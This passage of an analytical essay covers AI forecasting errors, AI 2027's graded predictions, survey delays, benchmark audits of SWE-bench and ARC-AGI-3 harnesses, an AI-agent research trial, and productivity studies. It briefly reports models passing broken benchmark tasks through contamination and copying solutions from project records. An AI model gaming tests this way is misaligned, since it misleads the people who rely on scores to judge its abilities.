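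A newer starting point may still have helped. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives some staff members' rankings, which show that only eight of the 41 most accurate forecasters answered before the o3 announcement. If timing had made no difference, we would expect about 14. This is weak evidence, since people who answered later may have differed in other ways too.

These forecasters weren't typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet those who expected this later did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it sooner. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all human work, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks matter.

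### Splitting an error about revenue

The same respondents badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. This example is useful for separating the two errors because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Its total of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion.

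The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36. Respondents also expected 3.4-fold growth, when the true growth was 4.75-fold, which is a factor of 1.4 higher. These two factors multiply to 1.9, so each error contributed about half. If respondents had applied the same expected growth to the correct starting figure, they would have predicted nearly $22 billion.

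Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth rate people assumed than to their starting figure. Many respondents who explained their answers described revenue doubling or tripling each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Which error mattered more depends on whether the median forecast or the written explanations better represent what people assumed. Either way, a current starting figure would have improved the forecast but left it far from correct.

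Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, was far too pessimistic about revenue, as she writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts of benchmark scores were somewhat too optimistic.

### Progress slower than AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. Its timeline was faster than the authors' own median forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

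AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but the group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power.

The overall percentage combines several kinds of error:

| Measure | Prediction | Result | Main source of the difference |
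|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% | Growth too slow |
| 80% time horizon | Line on the original graph | 66% of the predicted pace | A mistake in drawing the graph |
| 80% time horizon | Corrected line | 104% of the predicted pace | Almost no difference |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Growth slightly too fast |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A large speedup by the end of 2025 | Behind schedule | Starting estimate too high |

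In the last row, an error in the starting point made the forecast too early instead of too late. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score for research speedup came mostly from a change of mind about how large the speedup had been initially, and much less from slow growth. The formula covers this case too: if the true starting level is lower than the forecaster thought, k is below 1, log2(k) is negative and the predicted dates move later.

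Naam thinks that forecasts based on METR's horizons have this problem today. He found a gap between those horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google of a factor of 33 to 41, or just over five doublings. If the gap is taken at face value and horizons double every four months, forecasts for real work would be about 20 months too early. That correction is probably too large, because METR and the companies measure task length differently, but the slower growth on real tasks could push the dates back further.

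### How much the same forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts show how far new assumptions can move a date. Its members moved their dates later during 2025, and that December the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. Gary Marcus had already declared the scenario dead in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and welcomed Kokotajlo to the view that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

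The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives new median forecasts for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought this milestone required from three years to one.

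These changes matter far more than the starting point. Going from 1.5 hours to three years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 12 doublings. That takes 66 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, and 48 if each takes four. Requiring only one year of work brings the date forward another six months. The group's model is more complicated, but the arithmetic shows why a small change in the doubling time can move a distant date by a year or more, while replacing the 1.5-hour figure in FRI's survey moves it by about four months.

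The dates moved earlier again in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's new view that an AI able to take over all AI research will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. The group also says that if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

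Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. His complaint is partly about outdated starting points, but Anthropic's evidence was mainly about the rate of progress, and most of that evidence isn't public.

Marcus was right in 2025 that the group had backed away from 2027, but neither that change nor its return to 2027 is evidence about what AI will do. The grading is better evidence because it compares predictions with what happened. It showed that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, and the new forecast depends on a faster rate continuing.

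### Surveys that are old when they come out

A survey of experts can be out of date on the day it appears. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its latest survey took place in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. In those 21 months the best score on the ECI rose by about 24 points, as much as it had risen between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

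| Survey | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The previous survey's results came out much faster. AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023) and posted the results the following January in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Because the newest results took so long to appear, other researchers kept using the old ones. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave 2047 as the median in the most recent large survey, although the median forecast among surveyed researchers had moved to 2042 more than a year before.

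Progress since December 2024 is a reason for a date earlier than 2042 only if it exceeded what the researchers expected. They presumably expected AI to improve, so subtracting 21 months from 2042 would be a mistake. The pattern of earlier and earlier dates is a reason to suspect that the researchers have been underestimating progress, but it doesn't prove that the date will move again in the next survey.

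The wording of the question also matters more than the delay. When AI Impacts asked when AI could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and AI Impacts says the reason for so large a gap is unclear.

The choice of respondents could also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 responses after checks. Its researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies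 were. Company researchers see new models sooner, so their forecasts may have better starting points, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

The AI Digest survey was open in the same month as the AI Impacts survey and used almost the same definition of machines that outperform people at every task. Half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030, 12 years before the AI Impacts median. Both groups had access to the same models, so an outdated starting point is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

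## Avoiding the opposite mistake of judging AI by its best results

Someone who uses only the newest AI results can still reach the wrong conclusion, because those results can make AI look better than it is. Companies choose which scores to announce, and people share the attempts that worked. A high score may also come from a faulty test, or from a set-up that few users have. Even if the score is sound, the test may have little in common with the work somebody needs done.

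### Coding tests with broken questions

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI put this set together in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

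Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 problems, so the percentage applies only to the 138 hard ones. The faulty problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

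Faulty tests like these make models look worse than they are, but contamination makes them look better. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some original repairs or descriptions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved them all because of what it had seen in training, that alone added six points to its score. Nobody has measured either effect across the whole benchmark, so there is no simple way to work out the true score.

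OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but after auditing it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34%) to be. An independent audit described on LessWrong, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because it also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Without those tasks, its figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

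The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but if the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests or copying could explain some of those passes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

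But the faults can't explain the whole rise. Even if the models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points. The scores are good evidence that models got much better at this kind of work, though they don't reliably show that models can do 80% of it.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one day

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much a best score can depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

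| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed Astra to work. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

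The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all of them were tested with the same minimal harness. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do on these puzzles when a developer uses the features that come with it, but neither score measures how well Astra would do at other work.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different set-up. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score, not 13 times. Sol would probably have done better with the other set-up too, since OpenAI had reported in July that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores (*How enabling two settings tripled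 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Quoting only the 62.7% as Astra's limit is the opposite mistake, because it underrates Astra.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at max effort used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage, learning a new puzzle in fewer moves. It calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

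### Research papers that the original authors rejected

A published paper by an AI system is another kind of best result. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Such papers are cheap to write, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances. If each had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

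Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method that prevents this. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

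The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. Both papers still failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments, then wrote up negative results that didn't support their conclusions. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers did, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also ignored the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject the papers unread.

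Before the experiment, 12 of the researchers' collaborators predicted the outcome, giving a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. These experts therefore underrated the agents' engineering, though most expected them to fail at the research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose this as a possible bias. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model and harness probably wasn't the main cause. Stronger models have come out since, and testing them on new unpublished papers would show whether they do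 better.

### More code, but few more products

A company can measure how much code its developers write with AI more easily than it can measure the code's value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that colleagues usually review before accepting. Developers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools.

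The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate AI's share of this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, some of which could be due to chance. Developers also chose when to start using AI.

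The proposed changes did not get smaller, so developers weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later undid changes at about the same rate as before, which is mildly reassuring. According to He and colleagues, none of their checks show what the extra code was worth, and their estimates are closer to an upper bound than an average because conditions at the company were favourable.

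In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Increase with AI |
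|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

They explain the shrinking effect by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. With the values they estimate from autocomplete, one step of their model can be written as:

Y = (0.75 × X^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If a stage receives X times as much material from the stage before and people put in the same effort, it produces Y times as much output. Y can't exceed 1.59, however large X becomes. After the five steps from lines of code to releases, even unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases.

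Agents that work alongside a developer did better, raising releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between writing and releasing software may narrow. Developers' output also rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models help. In a study by He and colleagues, output grew as developers used AI more, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of heavier use from that of new models.

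More app releases don't necessarily mean more app use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

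Adoption has also grown more slowly than capability. The share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in eight. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a firm can adopt AI only once but may then use it much more. Still, forecasting AI's effect on the economy requires adoption figures as well as benchmark scores.

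### The sceptics' case about reliability

Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that deep learning works best when rough results will do and mistakes do little harm. He urged much more caution in fields such as radiology and driving, where a rare failure can kill someone. A system can do well on ordinary cases and still fail on unusual ones, and its average score doesn't show which cases it fails on.

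The title looks wrong now, given how far AI has advanced since 2022, but the argument about reliability has held up better. By the rough estimate from OpenAI's figures, the length of research task its agents could complete 80% of the time hardly changed between March and October 2026. In September 2026, Marcus still disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not contradict him on that narrow point.

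Andrej Karpathy made a related argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*AGI is still a decade away*). He expected agents to take about ten years to become dependable enough to work like employees. He compared them with self-driving cars, which performed impressively in demonstrations long before they were safe to sell. In his experience, each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years.

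We can use METR's curve for the chance of success to estimate how long each nine might take. The table assumes a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, a curve steepness (b) of 1, and a doubling time of four months.

| Success rate needed | Longest task at that rate now | Wait until 16-hour tasks reach that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 13 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 27 months |
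| 99.9% | 1 minute | 40 months |

Each nine takes about 13 months on this curve, which fits Karpathy's view that each takes roughly as long as the last, but not his view that the whole process needs a decade. Reaching 99.9% would take ten years only if horizons doubled just once a year. The calculation may be too optimistic, because it extends the curve to success rates far above those METR reports, and the small gain in OpenAI's 80% figure suggests that reliability on real work improves more slowly.

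Karpathy has since become more impressed by agents in technical work, as his April 2026 post shows. He also released Autoresearch that year, in which an agent repeatedly changes the code for training a small language model and keeps the changes that improve a fixed score. Neither contradicts his forecast, because a computer can check the results in both cases, but it can't check most of an employee's work.

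### The sceptics' case about slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the test with unpublished papers, accept that AI methods may improve quickly. But they argue that building useful products takes longer, and that changing organisations to use them takes longer still. Factories got little benefit from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production around it. On this view, a large jump in a benchmark score won't necessarily lead to a similar jump in what firms produce.

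The flat app ratings and the slow rise in the Census figures support them. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a partial counterexample. Very few of its pull requests were labelled as the work of AI before the June 2025 announcement, but about 90% were by April 2026, and the company changed its whole review process over that period. The company was unusually willing and worked in the field where AI is strongest. Its case shows that adoption can be fast when managers want it and the tools suit the work, but a hospital or a court would have more rules to change and more to lose from a mistake.

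Narayanan and Kapoor have also published results in AI's favour since then. In an earlier experiment, their group had an agent build and release an iPhone app on its own. In 2026 they argue that agents can do the engineering in AI research but not yet the open-ended parts. That claim is narrower and easier to test than "AI can't do research".

### Shumer's warning about free versions

In *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that spread widely in February 2026, Matt Shumer wrote that he could describe an app to an AI, leave the computer for hours and come back to finished work. He expected AI to change other office jobs in the same way soon. He said that people who found this hard to believe had often tried only free versions of AI tools, which were more than a year behind the paid ones. He advised them to pay for a subscription and select the strongest model.

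The advice is sensible for anyone who wants to know what the best systems can do, but "more than a year" seems too high. ChatGPT's free users had moved to GPT-5.2 Instant only two months earlier. Even a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 amounts to less than a year of progress at today's pace.

Shumer's essay was vague about the app and the model. Marcus criticised it for lacking data and for citing METR's time horizons without explaining that they refer to a 50% success rate. A reader who took "tasks of nearly five hours" to mean that the model could complete such tasks reliably would have been badly misled, because on METR's curve it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about three minutes.

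The essay's argument is weakest where it generalises from software to other jobs. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. A programmer may have an accurate impression of the best models and still judge poorly how they will affect accountancy.

### When "you haven't tried the latest model" is a fair reply

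Shumer's point has become a standard reply to anyone who reports that AI failed. Whether the reply is fair depends on what that person claimed.

| Claim | Is the reply fair? |
|---|---|
| "AI can't read a clock reliably", from a 2025 test | Yes, because the claim covers all systems and a retest is easy |
| "Agents can't write a publishable AI research paper", from the test of Opus 4.8 | Yes, if someone is willing to run a new test |
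| "Free ChatGPT gave my pupils wrong dates last week" | No, because the claim is about the product the pupils use |
| "We used AI all last year and saved no money" | No for last year's result, but it may matter for next year's plans |

The reply is a reason to run another test, and it becomes useful when the person making it offers one. They could run the prompt themselves, or name a model and agree beforehand on the settings, the tasks, the number of attempts and the success rate the model must reach. If the model falls short, they should accept the result.

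Without such an agreement, people can use the reply to defend any claim about AI against any evidence. Companies release new models so often that there is nearly always one the critic hasn't tried. When that one fails too, an enthusiast can point to the next release, or to a model that outsiders aren't allowed to use. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the strongest Anthropic model because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. It's reasonable to say that the unrestricted model might have done better, but not to count that possibility as a success.

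Sceptics can protect their claims in the same way, by attributing every good result to contamination or a special harness. Both are real problems, as the SWE-bench audits and the Astra comparison show. But a critic who suspects contamination should be willing to propose new questions, and to change their mind if the model answers them correctly.

The person replying should also check what caused the failure. A newer model may stop misreading an office's invoices, but it will save little time if the finance director insists on checking every one by hand.

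### Claims that go out of date more slowly

A claim about the best AI system can become wrong the day a company releases a new one, but a claim about a particular product holds until its maker changes it. Products can change quickly, as ChatGPT's voice mode did, but many organisations keep the same version of their software for years. If a nurse reports that her hospital's transcription tool mishears drug names, her complaint still stands when a better model exists elsewhere. She only needs to check whether the hospital has updated the tool.

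Claims about institutions often last longer still, because laws, contracts and professional rules seldom change when a model does. If a regulation requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a model's higher score on a medical exam doesn't remove that requirement. Working habits are less stable than laws. At the company He and colleagues studied, the claim that a colleague reviews nearly every change was true in early 2025 but false by April 2026.

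The claims that stay true longest are about demonstrated limits of a method. A model with no access to new information can't reliably report events after its training data end, however capable it is. A hidden test that requires an unmentioned function name will keep rejecting correct repairs even as models improve. Twenty successful runs can't establish that any system fails less than 1% of the time.

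A predicted limit deserves much less confidence than a demonstrated one. Yann LeCun's 2022 claim about what a model could never learn from text alone was a prediction, and so was the wall in Marcus's title. Even a demonstrated limit applies only while people keep using the same method. A chatbot that can search the web may well report last night's election result correctly, so anyone who says "AI doesn't know recent events" should check whether search was on.
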